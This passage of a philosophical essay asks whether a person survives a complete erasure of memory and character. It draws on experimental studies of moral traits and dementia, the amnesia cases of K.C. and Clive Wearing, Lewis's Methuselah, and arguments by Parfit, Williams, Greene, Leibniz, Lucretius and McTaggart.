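Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the 2014 finding about moral traits and extended the research to compare morality with ideology and religion. A related finding is that people see a good "true self" beneath a person's behaviour. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a recent replication with about 800 participants, people were more likely to think someone's true self had emerged after a change for the better than after a change for the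 worse.

None of these pills or operations removed everything. Erasure would take away Jim's conscience, personality, desires and memories together, so the scores suggest that people would see it as a far greater change than amnesia. They don't show whether people would think he had ceased to exist.

### The families of people with dementia

In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols studied real illnesses instead of invented stories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, they recruited 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, so that patients become dishonest, ignore social rules or lose their empathy. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) was a useful comparison because it mainly affects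 movement. The association's *Who Are You?* adds that most participants were patients' spouses or partners, and that all had frequent contact with the patients.

The relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity. Across the diseases, moral decline best predicted whether a patient seemed like a different person, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Strohminger told Pacific Standard, in *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass*, that "memory loss doesn't make someone seem like a different person", contrary to what generations of philosophers and psychologists had thought.

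These participants had lived with the changes, so their answers are in one way better evidence than reactions to a paragraph about Jim. But the same relative reported both the symptoms and the change in identity, and a husband hurt by his wife's new coldness might overstate both. The relatives also described the patients from outside, and Strohminger and Nichols suggested in their earlier paper that losing all your episodic memories might feel more serious to you than it looked to a friend.

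*Long-Term Adverse Effects After Electroconvulsive Therapy (ECT)* reports interviews with people who blamed their lasting memory loss on ECT, a treatment for severe depression that passes an electric current through the brain. One participant, Paula, asked "where is your sense of self" if you forget people, places and what you have done. Harriet, who had always read and learned, said the treatment had "destroyed who I was". The interviews were with people who had been harmed, so they don't show how often ECT causes such harm. Several participants had also lost their work or their ability to study, and those losses are hard to separate from the loss of their past.

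Harriet still said "I" when describing how she used to read all the time, so she may have felt that her old self was gone without believing that she had been a different person then.

### What "not the same person" means

*Nothing Personal* (Starmans and Bloom, 2018) argues that many experiments fail to separate similarity from numerical identity. If participants say that Jim is no longer the same person, they may mean only that he is now very different, as Sally's visitor did on meeting her in the institution.

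De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply with the example of Bob, who is kind at twenty and later becomes a cruel man who robs shops and kicks dogs. In the reverse story, he starts cruel and becomes kind. The amount of change is the same, but people are more willing to say that he is still Bob if he improves. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that similarity cannot explain this difference. They think people believe that a person's essence is morally good, and that losing this goodness therefore eliminates the person.

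Starmans and Bloom accept the difference between the two stories but not the conclusion. Their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, suggests that people may see a change for the better as smaller because it reveals something that was already there. Even if kindness is the most important thing about Bob, it doesn't follow that he would cease to exist without it. Starmans and Bloom ask whether anyone who has known a good person turn bad really thought that the person had disappeared and someone else had taken over the body. They allow that people may think this about severe dementia.

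Everyday dealings support Starmans and Bloom. Phineas Gage was a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed after an iron bar went through his head, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". But as Knobe points out in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, no one would find it plausible for a bank to refuse the injured man his money because he wasn't Phineas. De Freitas and colleagues would answer that the bank cares only about legal identity, which depends on superficial facts such as having the same body and date of birth. Starmans and Bloom reply that legal identity partly follows what people believe about personal identity. For example, if surgeons put Fred's brain into the body of Bob, who had died, the law would surely not treat the patient as Bob.

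### Counting the people in the story

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested the criticism in *One—But Not the Same*. They gave participants stories from the earlier research, asked the usual questions, and then asked how many people each story described. Someone who literally believes that a new person has replaced Jim should count two.

Their first experiment, which included 268 participants in the final analysis, used a story about a man named Phineas. As in earlier work, people were more inclined to say that the original man no longer existed if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. But 92.0% of those who read that he became cruel counted the man before and after the change as one person, as did 93.1% of those who read that he became kind.

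For the second experiment, they adapted Jim's transplant and analysed the answers of 171 people. In this table, the averages run from 1, for strong agreement that the patient is still Jim, to 7, for strong disagreement:

| After the transplant | "Still Jim", Strohminger and Nichols | "Still Jim", Schwenkler and colleagues | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.93 | 86.0% |
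| No memories | 3.7 | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| No moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.22 | 93.2% |

Participants were less willing to call the patient Jim if he had lost his memories, but they were no more likely to say there were two people. Almost all of them agreed that the patient without memories was born in Chicago, where Jim had grown up. So most people seem to think that the patient survives amnesia as a changed version of himself. This is the best experimental evidence so far on the amnesia case, because the researchers asked about numerical identity without using the ambiguous phrase "the same person".

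The wording may still have influenced the result. Schwenkler and colleagues rewrote the story to avoid implying that the patient had existed before the operation, but in the memory version they kept the statement that he could no longer remember anything from before the accident, which suggests that he once could. The counting question would also be of little use if people answered "one" however much the story changed.

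Another experiment shows that people sometimes think a new person has replaced the old one. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) describes a study by Finlay and Starmans about Tom, who receives brain tissue from someone who has died. Most participants did not think Tom's identity had changed when 75% of his brain came from the donor, but most thought it had when the whole brain did. Finlay and Starmans had used ordinary objects to explain the difference between being similar and being the same individual, so their participants probably understood the question. Still, a substantial minority thought Tom was there even with an entirely new brain. They would presumably also say that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's patient with a brain tumour survives, since she is in much the same position.

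Tom's new brain once belonged to someone else, so participants had another person to identify him with. After an erasure, the patient still has her own brain, so there is no one else to identify her with. Based on the experiments on Jim and Tom, people might well count one person in this case too, but no one has yet asked them to count after a complete erasure.

De Freitas and Rips also describe a study in which Jane and Anne exchange brains. Asked who could use the gym membership Jane had paid for, most people chose both the person with Jane's body and the person with her mind. These answers may reflect judgements about fairness rather than a belief that Jane can be two people at once. In De Freitas and Rips's own experiments, in which one person becomes two, participants were less likely to judge that both were the original once they understood the practical consequences, such as both having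 a right to share a bedroom with the original's spouse.

### K.C. and Clive Wearing

Some people have lost nearly all their episodic memories. One of the best known is Kent Cochrane, a Canadian whom researchers called K.C. In 1981, when he was thirty, he crashed his motorcycle and severely injured his brain, including both hippocampi. Afterwards he couldn't recall a single event he had lived through. He knew his brother had died, for example, but had no memory of hearing the news. He couldn't form lasting memories of new events either. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would do the next day, he said his mind was blank.

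He could still speak, read and reason normally, and could explain the difference between stalactites and stalagmites. He knew how to play chess, though he couldn't remember ever playing it. He recognised his family, and could point out their summer cottage on a map without remembering any of his visits.

His character did change, from outgoing and adventurous before the crash to quieter and more passive after it. When Tulving asked him to rate his own personality, his ratings matched his mother's description of his new personality, not his old one. He had somehow learned what he was like without remembering anything he had done. Tierney and colleagues cite research on such patients as evidence that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from memories of events.

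Clive Wearing was an English conductor and an expert on Renaissance music. In 1985, when he was forty-six, a herpes virus infected his brain and destroyed the parts that form new memories. After that, he forgot most experiences in less than a minute. He constantly felt that he had just woken up, and he compared the time before each awakening to being dead. He filled a diary with entries saying that he was now awake for the first time, and crossed out the earlier ones as false. He had also lost almost all memory of particular events in his life, and some of his general knowledge.

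But he could still read music, play the piano and conduct a choir through a piece. He knew his wife, Deborah, and loved her. When she came back after a few minutes out of the room, he greeted her as if they had been apart for years.

Wearing's case is awkward for the view that survival depends on chains of episodic memory alone. Nothing he remembered in the morning came from the day before, so that view implies that a new man woke up every day, one who had never met Deborah but was delighted to see her. Shoemaker's broader account avoids this because Wearing's love for Deborah and his skill at the piano lasted overnight. McMahan and Olson would also say that he survived, so his case does not favour any one of the main rivals to the memory criterion.

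Both men resemble the woman in the amnesia case, because they lost their memories of their pasts but kept many of their skills and attachments. They were worse off than she is in one way, because neither could form lasting memories of new experiences. K.C.'s change of character and Wearing's loss of knowledge also went beyond anything that happens to her.

Neither man's mind was close to being erased. If Wearing's had been, he would not have known Deborah or what a piano was, and he would have had to learn to talk again. Advanced dementia can take away language, skills and the ability to recognise one's family, but it also takes away the ability to relearn them, so a patient moves closer to the mindless case instead of starting again. Hermida's crash patient, who grows a new cerebrum and learns to read again, has no real counterpart.

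People can also easily underestimate what remains in a patient with amnesia. Strohminger and Nichols recall that the neurologist Oliver Sacks wondered whether one man with profound memory loss had been "de-souled", but changed his mind after watching him take communion at Mass.

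## Is forgetting over centuries different from being erased at once?

K.C. lost his past in a single motorcycle crash. Most people lose much of theirs too, but so slowly that they hardly notice, and nobody thinks a woman of sixty must have died because she remembers so little of being ten. In the gradual case, this ordinary forgetting goes on for centuries. By nine hundred, the woman has about as little left of her first mind as a patient just after an erasure, so she may seem to have suffered the same loss more slowly.

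For an animalist, the speed of forgetting makes no difference because the same organism is alive throughout. McMahan could say much the same about the person's brain. But speed may matter a great deal if survival depends on the mind, and also to someone deciding whether such a long life would be worth having.

### Lewis's Methuselah

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis supposes that Methuselah, who in the Bible lives to 969, gradually loses his old memories as new ones crowd them out. At 150, he remembers hardly anything from before he was twenty. Noonan writes in *Personal Identity* that by 900, Methuselah remembers nothing he did at 24 and has none of the ambitions, interests or character traits he had then. Lewis thinks ordinary people exaggerate when they say they will be different persons in later life. But for Methuselah, he writes, "the fading out of personal identity looms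 large as a fact of life". Lewis wanted a theory on which Methuselah would literally become a different person after about 150 years.

Lewis's theory divides a life into person-stages. In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he describes a stage as a physical object that walks, talks and thinks as a person does, but begins abruptly and soon ends. Two stages are "R-related" if they have the right psychological links. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, quotes Lewis's definition of a person as a collection of stages, all R-related to one another, that is not part of any larger such collection.

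To get a definite result, Lewis pretends that the R-relation has a sharp limit. Two of Methuselah's stages are R-related if and only if they are no more than 137 years apart. His whole life of 969 years is then not a person, because its first and last stages are not R-related. A stretch of fifty years is not a person either, because it is part of a longer stretch whose stages are all R-related. The persons are the stretches of exactly 137 years.

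One of these persons lasts from Methuselah's birth until he is 137, another from his first birthday until he is 138, and the last from his 832nd birthday until his death at 969. There are 833 if we count only those that begin at his birth or on a birthday. But a person can begin at any moment, so this one life contains infinitely many. Only seven would fit end to end, with ten years left over.

Lewis accepts that persons can overlap, much as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. His way of counting persons makes this sound less strange. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity*, which share the title of his paper, explain that two persons are "identical at a time" if both exist then and have the same stage. If we count this way, there is just one person in Methuselah's bed on any given night.

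### Fading and erasure in numbers

Connectedness fades gradually rather than stopping at a sharp limit. Suppose Methuselah's connectedness to any given day falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 137 years, where 1 represents the number of connections that normally hold from one day to the next. It passes one half after 68.5 years.

The table compares two versions of his life, one in which he only forgets at this rate and one in which a clinic also erases his mind on his 400th birthday. For each version, it shows how he is related at various ages to himself at 399.

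| Age | Connectedness, fading only | Connectedness, with the erasure | Continuity, fading only | Continuity, with the erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 0.99 | 0 | Unbroken | Broken |
| 467½ | 0.5 | 0 | Unbroken | Broken |
| 536 | 0 | 0 | Unbroken | Broken |
| 900 | 0 | 0 | Unbroken | Broken |

From 536 onwards, connectedness is zero in both versions, but continuity holds in only one. In his reply to Lewis, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit explains that continuity can be defined so that it has no degrees. It holds if and only if every link in the chain is strong enough, so a long chain is no weaker than a short one. If each link must have a strength of at least one half, fifteen links of about 65 years each are enough to join Methuselah's birth to his death. After the erasure, no link joins him at 401 to himself at 399.

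On Parfit's psychological criterion, a Methuselah who only forgets gradually is one person for all 969 years, but if his mind is erased at 400, he stops existing then and somebody else lives in his body for the remaining 569 years.

But the chain would also stay unbroken if a clinic replaced a whole mind over two days, half on each day, because Parfit requires only half the normal connections. Few people would find this much better than erasure, so if slow forgetting is better, continuity can't be the only reason.

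Slow forgetting has the advantage of leaving time to do things. A woman whose mind changes completely over 137 years can raise children, keep a friend for sixty years and finish most of what she starts. Slow changes also tend to grow out of the mind that came before. Someone who loses her faith after years of doubt has changed because of what she read and lived through, even if she later forgets the doubts. Weber argued that a lasting object has to cause its own later states, and her old mind helps cause her new one. When the clinic puts in new traits over two days, the old traits do not help cause them.

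### One man or infinitely many?

Lewis compares persons to trains. A train consists of all the cars joined by a chain of couplings, so the first and last cars belong to the same train even though they aren't directly coupled. If persons were like trains in this respect, Methuselah would be one person. But Lewis's definition requires every stage of a person to be R-related to every other, as though each car had to be coupled to all the rest.

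Noonan works out what follows from this. Suppose we give the person in Methuselah's place a new name each year, from M1 to M900. Lewis wants "M1 is M900" to be false. But Methuselah changes so little in a year that none of the claims "M1 is M2", "M2 is M3" and so on is definitely false. They can't all be true, because then M1 would be M900. So at least one must be neither definitely true nor definitely false, though nobody can say which.

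A stranger consequence of Lewis's view is that two people can be in the same place, thinking the same thoughts. For any two neighbouring years, surely a single person was there in both. But on Lewis's view, no single person was there in both year 1 and year 900, so whoever was there in year 1 must have stopped existing after some later year, say year 120. Somebody was there in both year 120 and year 121, and that must have been someone else, so two people were there in year 120. Olson objected to theories on which two thinkers share one chair, and on Lewis's there are infinitely many. Noonan points out that we could instead say that physical and psychological continuity make Methuselah one person throughout.

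*Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001) argues that Lewis's way of counting cannot save his view, which it calls highly implausible. Even if there is only one person in Methuselah's bed each night by that count, at age 400 he can't tell how long he has to live. One of the persons who share his present stage began at age 263 and is about to end, while another has just begun and will last until age 537.

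Parfit made a similar objection about a person who divides in two, and it works equally well here. Suppose Methuselah at 400 wants to be alive at 450. There will be a stage at 450 that is R-related to his present one, but it won't belong to the person who began at 263, so for that person, the wrong person survives.

Lewis replied that a shared stage does the thinking for everyone who shares it, so it cannot want something on behalf of only one of them. Its wish to survive must be either "let all of us survive" or "let at least one of us survive", and he thinks the weaker wish is enough. Methuselah could hardly have the stronger wish, because after his first 137 years one of the overlapping persons is coming to an end at every moment. The weaker wish can come true for any date up to 137 years ahead, but no later.

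On Lewis's account, fading therefore differs from erasure. When Methuselah's mind fades, the persons end one at a time, and each leaves behind others who shared almost all of its life. An erasure at 400 ends all the remaining persons at once.

*Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) describes Theodore Sider's way to avoid the crowding. On Sider's view, a person is a single momentary stage, and "I will be alive in fifty years" means that a suitably related stage will exist then. If the relation reaches 137 years, Methuselah at 400 can truly say "I will be alive at 500" but not "I will be alive at 600". A hundred years later, he will be able to say both. This leaves one thinker in the chair, but most people don't use "person" to mean something that lasts only a moment.

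### Past and future selves

Parfit suggested changing how people talk about a long life instead of dividing it among many persons. In "Personal Identity" (1971), he imagined beings whose bodies last forever but whose memories, traits and plans last only for a time. Their minds are continuous and never divide, which gives them a reason to call themselves immortal. But the word "I" would be much less useful to them than to us. If one of them said "I spent some years at sea", listeners could not assume the speaker remembered the sea or had any trait or plan left from that time.

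Parfit proposed that these beings use "I" only for the closest connections. After a great change of character or loss of memory, they would say, for example, that a past self had gone to sea, and could explain how closely they were related to that self. Speakers could decide how much change was enough to speak of a past self, and decide differently on different occasions. He thought that people with lives of ordinary length could talk like this too.

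This is a way of describing connectedness, and it doesn't require anyone to stop existing when a past self ends. At nine hundred, the woman could say that a past self got married in Lisbon and still accept that she has been one person all along.

It may also bear on how much she should care about her distant future. Many people care less about their distant future simply because it is far off. Parfit defends caring less for a different reason, that fewer of their present hopes, plans, loves and ideals will survive until then. He admits that this can lead people to act against their own interests, since self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. But he denies that it is irrational, because what matters in survival, unlike identity, comes in degrees. If the woman's concern faded at the same even rate as in the illustration, at eighty she would care half as much about a pain at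 148 as about the same pain tomorrow, and not at all about a pain at 217.

This is hard to check against people's feelings, because when forgetting is gradual, connections fade as time passes. Erasure separates the two, because a pain the next day would be close in time but would come after every connection had gone. If people would dread that pain as much as Williams thought, weak connections can't fully explain why a pain centuries away seems so remote.

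### Kagan and Jo-Jo

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has his own version of the Methuselah case, which John Martin Fischer quotes in an essay for Big Questions Online. Kagan imagines living to 969. When he is about 200, his friends start calling him Jo-Jo. By 400 he has forgotten that anyone ever called him Shelly, or that he grew up in Chicago. He loses interest in philosophy and perhaps takes up organic chemistry. He begins to lose his compassion at around 300, and by 500 he cares only about himself.

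Kagan accepts that he would be Jo-Jo, but wants to say "It's me, but so what?" He concludes that we want to survive with a personality similar enough to our current one, and that survival alone is not enough.

Fischer replies that ordinary lives contain similar changes. At sixty-four, he remembers nothing of being four, and his values are very different from those he had at thirteen or twenty-one. Some people go through sudden religious or political conversions. It doesn't follow that their earlier selves had no reason to care about what happened to them later. So Fischer thinks Kagan should care about Jo-Jo.

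His best example is the four-year-old, because so little of a small child's mind lasts for sixty years. Parents who save for their child's old age believe they are helping that child, even though the child will forget this whole period. The other examples are less convincing. A man of sixty-four usually still has the language he spoke at thirteen and much of his temperament, whereas Jo-Jo has almost nothing left. We could agree with Fischer about ordinary changes and still think that concern should end when no psychological connections remain.

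Kagan's story also makes Jo-Jo unpleasant, and the experiments on moral change suggest that his unpleasantness could affect people's reactions more than his forgetting does. Jo-Jo loses his memories, his interests and his kindness, so it is hard to know which loss makes Kagan indifferent to him. If Jo-Jo had forgotten Chicago but become wiser and gentler, some people might be glad to become him.

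One of Fischer's readers noticed another difference. Kagan knows in advance exactly how his values will change, and he hates the result. People ordinarily expect their values to change, but they don't know how and have no reason to think they'll come to value the opposite of what they value now. Fischer agreed and concluded that even if Kagan is right not to care about Jo-Jo, we can't assume the same about long lives in general.

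Kagan could reply that having good values wouldn't make the distant person any less of a stranger. Many kind people may be alive in nine hundred years, but that gives nobody a selfish reason to want to live long enough to be one of them, and the woman at the clinic needs such a reason.

### The Makropulos case

Bernard Williams made this need a condition of any endless life worth wanting. His paper "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its name from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a singer, Elina Makropulos. An elixir has kept her at 42 for three hundred years, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She refuses to take any more of the elixir and dies.

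Williams sets two conditions. The person who lives forever must clearly be me, and the life ahead must be suitably related to the aims I have now in wanting to survive at all. The most important of these aims are what he calls categorical desires. Greene contrasts them with the desire for dental treatment. You may want the treatment if you are going to keep living, but you don't want to keep living so that you can have it. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see your children grow up, gives you a reason to stay alive.

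These conditions lead to a dilemma. Williams thinks that having a character means having and seeking only a limited range of experiences. If the woman's character stays the same, then in a long enough life she will have had them all and will be bored by the repetition. If her character changes so that she keeps finding new interests, those interests give her no reason to want to survive now, because she doesn't have them yet. After enough change, it may also no longer be clear that she is the same person.

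Williams also considered a series of lives with no memory of one another, which would be like repeated erasure. He rejected this too, because even if the same person lived them all, she could not connect what she wanted in one life with anything that would satisfy her in the next.

Critics have questioned whether boredom is inevitable. The philosopher Thomas Nagel could not imagine getting bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored. Greene describes someone who walks at dawn, gardens for a couple of hours and watches the sunset with a glass of wine, and doubts that this person would have to tire of this routine. *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability* (Altshuler, 2015) argues that the dispute depends partly on temperament, which affects how people think about personal identity, and partly on two different senses of "desire". Fischer adds that people living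 for thousands of years should be free to end their lives if they became unbearable. That choice makes the risk of boredom a much weaker reason to refuse the elixir, since even Elina could stop taking it.

Greene also has a more general argument. Doctors treat depression and anxiety by changing patients' brains, and nobody thinks a patient who recovers has become someone else. Boredom presumably depends on the brain too, so Williams would have to show that the brain states involved in boredom are necessary for the same person to go on existing. It is hard to see why they would be.

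A drug that relieved boredom without affecting memory would make forgetting unnecessary, but some people might not want it. If a woman was bored because she had nothing left worth doing, the drug would only stop her from minding.

### Forgetting as a cure for boredom

Greene's main objection to Williams is that repetition bores us only if we remember it. If you have completely forgotten an earlier meal in a restaurant, the same dish at the same table can seem fresh and exciting. No finite brain could store unlimited memories, and living longer would not by itself improve anyone's memory, yet Williams assumed that people who lived forever would forget nothing. When he did consider forgetting, he imagined erasing all memories between one life and the next.

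Greene recommends something closer to ordinary memory, which is fairly accurate about the recent past and fades further back. Even an endless life need never seem repetitive as long as it offers more variety than a person can remember at one time. If people keep their natural memories, Greene suggests leaving at least a few hundred years between very similar series of experiences.

The cure would have worked quickly enough for Elina if her memories had faded evenly over 137 years. At 342, she would have remembered nothing from before she was 205. She could have learned a part at 30 and learned it again at 200 without knowing she had sung it before.

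However, research on amnesia suggests that losing memories of events might not be enough to prevent boredom. Like K.C. with chess, a singer might forget every performance of an opera and still know the whole score. She would not hear it as a newcomer does, and it might bore her without her knowing why. To make it new again, she would also have to forget the music, and perhaps some of her training. But a psychological theory also counts knowledge and skills towards survival, so the more of them she lost, the less of her would survive.

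She could also forget too quickly. Clive Wearing had little chance to get tired of anything, but hardly anyone would want to live as he did. Her memories would have to last long enough for friendships and projects, but not so long that everything became familiar.

Even slow forgetting would affect her longest commitments. If the woman married at twenty, she would lose her last memory of the wedding by age 157. She and her husband could still be married at 300, because they could go on loving each other from one year to the next without remembering how it began. She would find it harder to keep a promise she had made to a dying friend once she had forgotten the friend.

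*Identity, Immortality, Happiness: Pick Two* (Edelman, 2018) is more pessimistic. Edelman argues that creatures like us need to remember the past and learn from it to predict the future, and that an urge to seek out new things helps us learn. A significant part of our identity therefore consists of the experience we have accumulated and are driven to add to. If this is right, forgetting would keep the world new for the woman only by removing the experience her curiosity had led her to gain.

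Another objection is that her life would still repeat itself, even if she didn't notice. Greene mentions Ben Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add nothing to how well a person's life goes as a whole. If so, reliving a summer she had forgotten would add nothing, however much she enjoyed it. Greene replies, in discussing a machine that produces endless pleasure, that this might limit how good a life could become, but living longer wouldn't make it worse.

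### How much can she forget?

Greene's remedy is less drastic than what happens to Methuselah, who loses his character as well as his memories. Greene argues that someone could forget the distant past and keep the same character throughout, and finds this compatible with most theories of survival. Bodily theories set no limit on how much the mind can change, and theories based on chains of memory require only links between neighbouring periods. A theory that required direct memories would rule the remedy out, because the person would eventually remember nothing of her earliest years.

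With the even fade, much depends on what she keeps. Suppose that what she must forget to avoid boredom makes up 30% of her connections, and that her values, temperament, language and attachments make up the rest and never change. Her connectedness to any given day then falls from 1 to 0.7 over 137 years and stays there. At 900, she still has well over half the normal connections to herself at 24. If Lewis's R-relation required only half, her whole life would belong to one person.

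Now suppose she has to forget 60%. Her connectedness falls below one half after about 114 years and levels off at 0.4. The chain from each year to the next is still unbroken, so on Parfit's criterion she survives. But on Lewis's definition, with the same requirement of one half, her life would contain many overlapping persons who each lasted about 114 years.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones would vary from person to person. If the woman lives mainly for her friends, she can forget last century's dinners without losing what makes her want to go on. But if she lives for music and has to forget it to enjoy it again, the cure removes what she wanted to survive for.

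Her character would probably change as well over 900 years, unless someone found a way to prevent it. Williams's second condition would then be hard to meet, because at 80 she has no aims that her life at 900 could fulfil. But she doesn't need such aims to want the next few decades, and she can expect that at 110 she will have new aims that give her reason to want the decades after that. This could go on indefinitely without ever giving her a reason at 80 to care about being alive at 900. Williams asked for such a reason, but she may not need one to decide whether to accept the next treatment.

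If a person's mind changes completely over 137 years, her present aims can extend at most 137 years ahead, and that limit moves forward as she gets older. If a clinic is going to erase her mind tomorrow, her aims can extend only until then.

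## What is survival worth if nothing is remembered?

Even if the woman at the clinic concludes that she will still exist after an erasure, because the same animal or the same conscious brain will continue, she may doubt that existing will do her any good, since none of her present aims will survive. Leibniz held that a man could forget his whole life and remain the same man, but thought that such a man would have no reason to want even the best of futures.

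### Becoming King of China

In section 34 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686; in English in *Leibniz's Monadology and Associated Texts*), Leibniz argues that a human soul that lost all memory of its past would have no reason to want to last forever. It would be no better off than the souls of animals, which he believed last forever but never reflect on themselves, and so for practical purposes might as well have perished.

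Leibniz then supposes that a man can suddenly become King of China, but only by forgetting what he has been, as if he were born anew. He asks whether this would not be the same in practice as destroying the man and creating a king in his place at the same instant. He concludes that the man has no reason to want it. The argument seems to have four steps:

1. If someone destroyed the man and created a new king, the man would gain nothing.
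2. Nobody could perceive any difference between that outcome and one in which the man became king and forgot his past.
3. A difference that nobody can perceive gives the man no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.
4. So the man would gain nothing by becoming king on these terms.

Leibniz needs the third step, though he doesn't state it. He calls the two outcomes only "practically" the same because he believes the man's soul continues to exist in one of them. He can therefore say that Sleidan made young again would still be Sleidan, but that Sleidan would have had no reason to look forward to being made young again.

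The third step is doubtful, because a difference can be very important even if nobody can perceive it. Suppose someone killed your friend overnight and left a perfect double who sincerely believed she was your friend. Nobody would ever notice, but your friend would have lost her life. The story of the king is probably persuasive for a simpler reason. By the time the man had the throne, he would have forgotten everything he might have wanted it for.

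Leibniz did not expect anyone to lose their memory permanently after death. Pasini (2016), in *G.W. Leibniz's Anti-Death Perspective*, quotes a poem that Leibniz wrote when his friend Queen Sophie Charlotte of Prussia died in 1705. According to the poem, souls in God's kingdom will never forget what they are now, because otherwise they would be beyond reward and punishment.

### If your atoms came together again

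The Roman poet Lucretius considered a more extreme kind of renewal in the first century BC, in *De Rerum Natura* (trans. William Ellery Leonard, 1916). In Book III he argues that death is nothing to us. We felt no distress when Carthage went to war with Rome, because we did not exist yet, and we will feel none after we die. He then imagines that, after our death, time brings our matter back into its present arrangement and we live again. Even this would not concern us, he says, once what he calls *repetentia nostri* had been interrupted.

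The translation of this phrase matters to the erasure case. Dickinson College Commentaries explains it as the recollection of our earlier selves, which erasure destroys as thoroughly as death does. Leonard translates it as "the self-succession of our sense", which sounds more like unbroken experience. The woman could keep that if she stayed awake during the erasure. But earlier in the book, Lucretius says that a mind so changed that it has lost every recollection is not far from dead, so he would probably have thought erasure little better than death, whichever translation is right.

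He says time is so long that the particles we are made of have probably been in the same order before, yet we feel no distress about what happened to the people they formed. He infers that we need not care about people our matter may form later. The trouble with this inference is that people generally care less about the past than about the future. Someone who had a painful operation last year may be untroubled by it now and still dread another one next week, although both operations are hers.

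Lucretius also argues that a man can suffer only if he exists at the time. This is a good reason not to fear pain after death, if death is the end of us. But it gives the woman no comfort if she survives the erasure, because she could still suffer.

### McTaggart's forgetful lives

The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart believed that each of us has probably lived before and will live many more times, without remembering one life in the next. In *Human Pre-Existence* (1904), he asks whether such an immortality would be worth having. He thinks memory is valuable mainly because it can make us wiser and morally better, and let us know that we have loved the people around us before. If the past could give us these benefits without memory, losing our memories need not make our later lives worthless.

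McTaggart thinks wisdom depends less on knowing facts than on judging them well. Someone who had spent a lifetime learning might lose the facts at death but begin the next life with a stronger mind. He compares progress to a rising tide, in which each wave falls back, but not as far as it advanced. Moral character can also last without memory. He had forgotten most of the good and bad things he had done, but believed each had left a trace on his character.

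He finds love much harder to explain, because no new friend can replace an old one. If rebirth meant losing his friends and finding others, he says, it would be better to look forward to annihilation. He answers that we value the friendship itself, not our memories of particular conversations and kindnesses. Old friends have forgotten most of these, and their friendship is no weaker for it. He also believes that reality is ultimately spiritual and that people who love each other belong together in it, so they will keep meeting. Anyone who rejects this metaphysics has no reason to expect them to meet again.

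A 1910 article in The Spectator used McTaggart's ideas to answer Leibniz. It describes memory as "no more than a gigantic notebook" and argues that if the notebook were destroyed, the mind would start another and fill it with similar things, because its interests would be the same. The writer was sure that Leibniz was wrong about the king, but admitted that nobody could refute him by logic and that people could only examine their own reactions.

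A good defence of survival in the amnesia case is that the woman wakes with her skill at the cello, her judgement and her temper, all of which her earlier life helped to form. If her husband is at the bedside, they may well come to love each other again for some of the same reasons as before.

### When character goes too

An erasure also destroys what McTaggart expected to last. The woman loses the judgement she gained from experience and the habits she formed by resisting temptation. Her husband may still be at the bedside, but nothing in her will draw her to him. The notebook is gone, and so are the interests that would have led her to fill a new one in the same way.

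McTaggart accepts this limit to his defence. If one life neither continued into the next nor affected it, he says, it would hardly make sense to claim that one person had lived both. The woman's earlier life might still affect her later one from outside, since she could leave herself money and a kind teacher, but she could do the same for a stranger.

McTaggart also answers the objection that rebirth without memory is no better than destroying one self and creating another like it. He argues that a self is nothing apart from its qualities, so if those qualities develop without a break, the same self must still exist. An erasure breaks this development, so his answer doesn't show that the woman survives. In *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology*, McTaggart (1901) also argues that no self can ever perish. He would therefore probably have to deny that a clinic could erase anyone completely, much as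 Leibniz denied that a soul could lose every trace of its past.

McTaggart also makes a point that doesn't depend on character. He says that even if we had to start afresh each time, immortality might still be of some value, because most people think life is worth living and immortality would give us more of it. But a stranger's good life would add just as much good life to the world. The woman has a selfish reason to prefer her own only if she thinks it matters that the extra life will be hers, and Parfit argued that this doesn't matter in itself.

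### Dividing in two

Parfit's best-known argument for this is about fission, in which a person divides. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing one half of a patient's cerebrum, and the patient survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its imaginary case on this fact. If surgeons destroyed one half of your cerebrum and moved the other into a body without a cerebrum, whoever woke up would have your memories and character, so any psychological-continuity theory implies that you would have survived.

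Now suppose the surgeons keep both halves of your brain and put each into a different body. Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, and both seem to remember your life. You can't be both, because they are two people and you are one, and saying that you are Lefty and not Righty would be arbitrary. Lewis's response is that two overlapping persons shared your body all along. The more common response is that you survive only if exactly one future person is psychologically continuous with you. On this view, you are neither Lefty nor Righty, and the operation ends your existence.

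That oddly implies that you survive if the surgeons save half of your cerebrum but not if they save both halves. If existing were what you cared about, you should ask them to destroy one half, but few people would see any reason to do so.

Parfit (1993) argues that identity is a one-one relation, since one person can't be identical with two, but that what matters in survival need not be. If Lefty alone had woken up, you would have had everything that matters. Righty's waking in another room takes nothing away from your relation to Lefty, so you still have what matters in Lefty and, by the same reasoning, in Righty. Since you are neither of them, you can have what matters without continuing to exist.

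Philosophers still dispute whether Parfit's fission argument works. Parfit meant it to attack the claim that what matters is being identical with someone or other who is alive at the future time. Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, says the argument fails against that claim and offers a version meant to succeed. Noonan (2024), in *The fission argument cannot be correct*, says no version could establish Parfit's conclusion.

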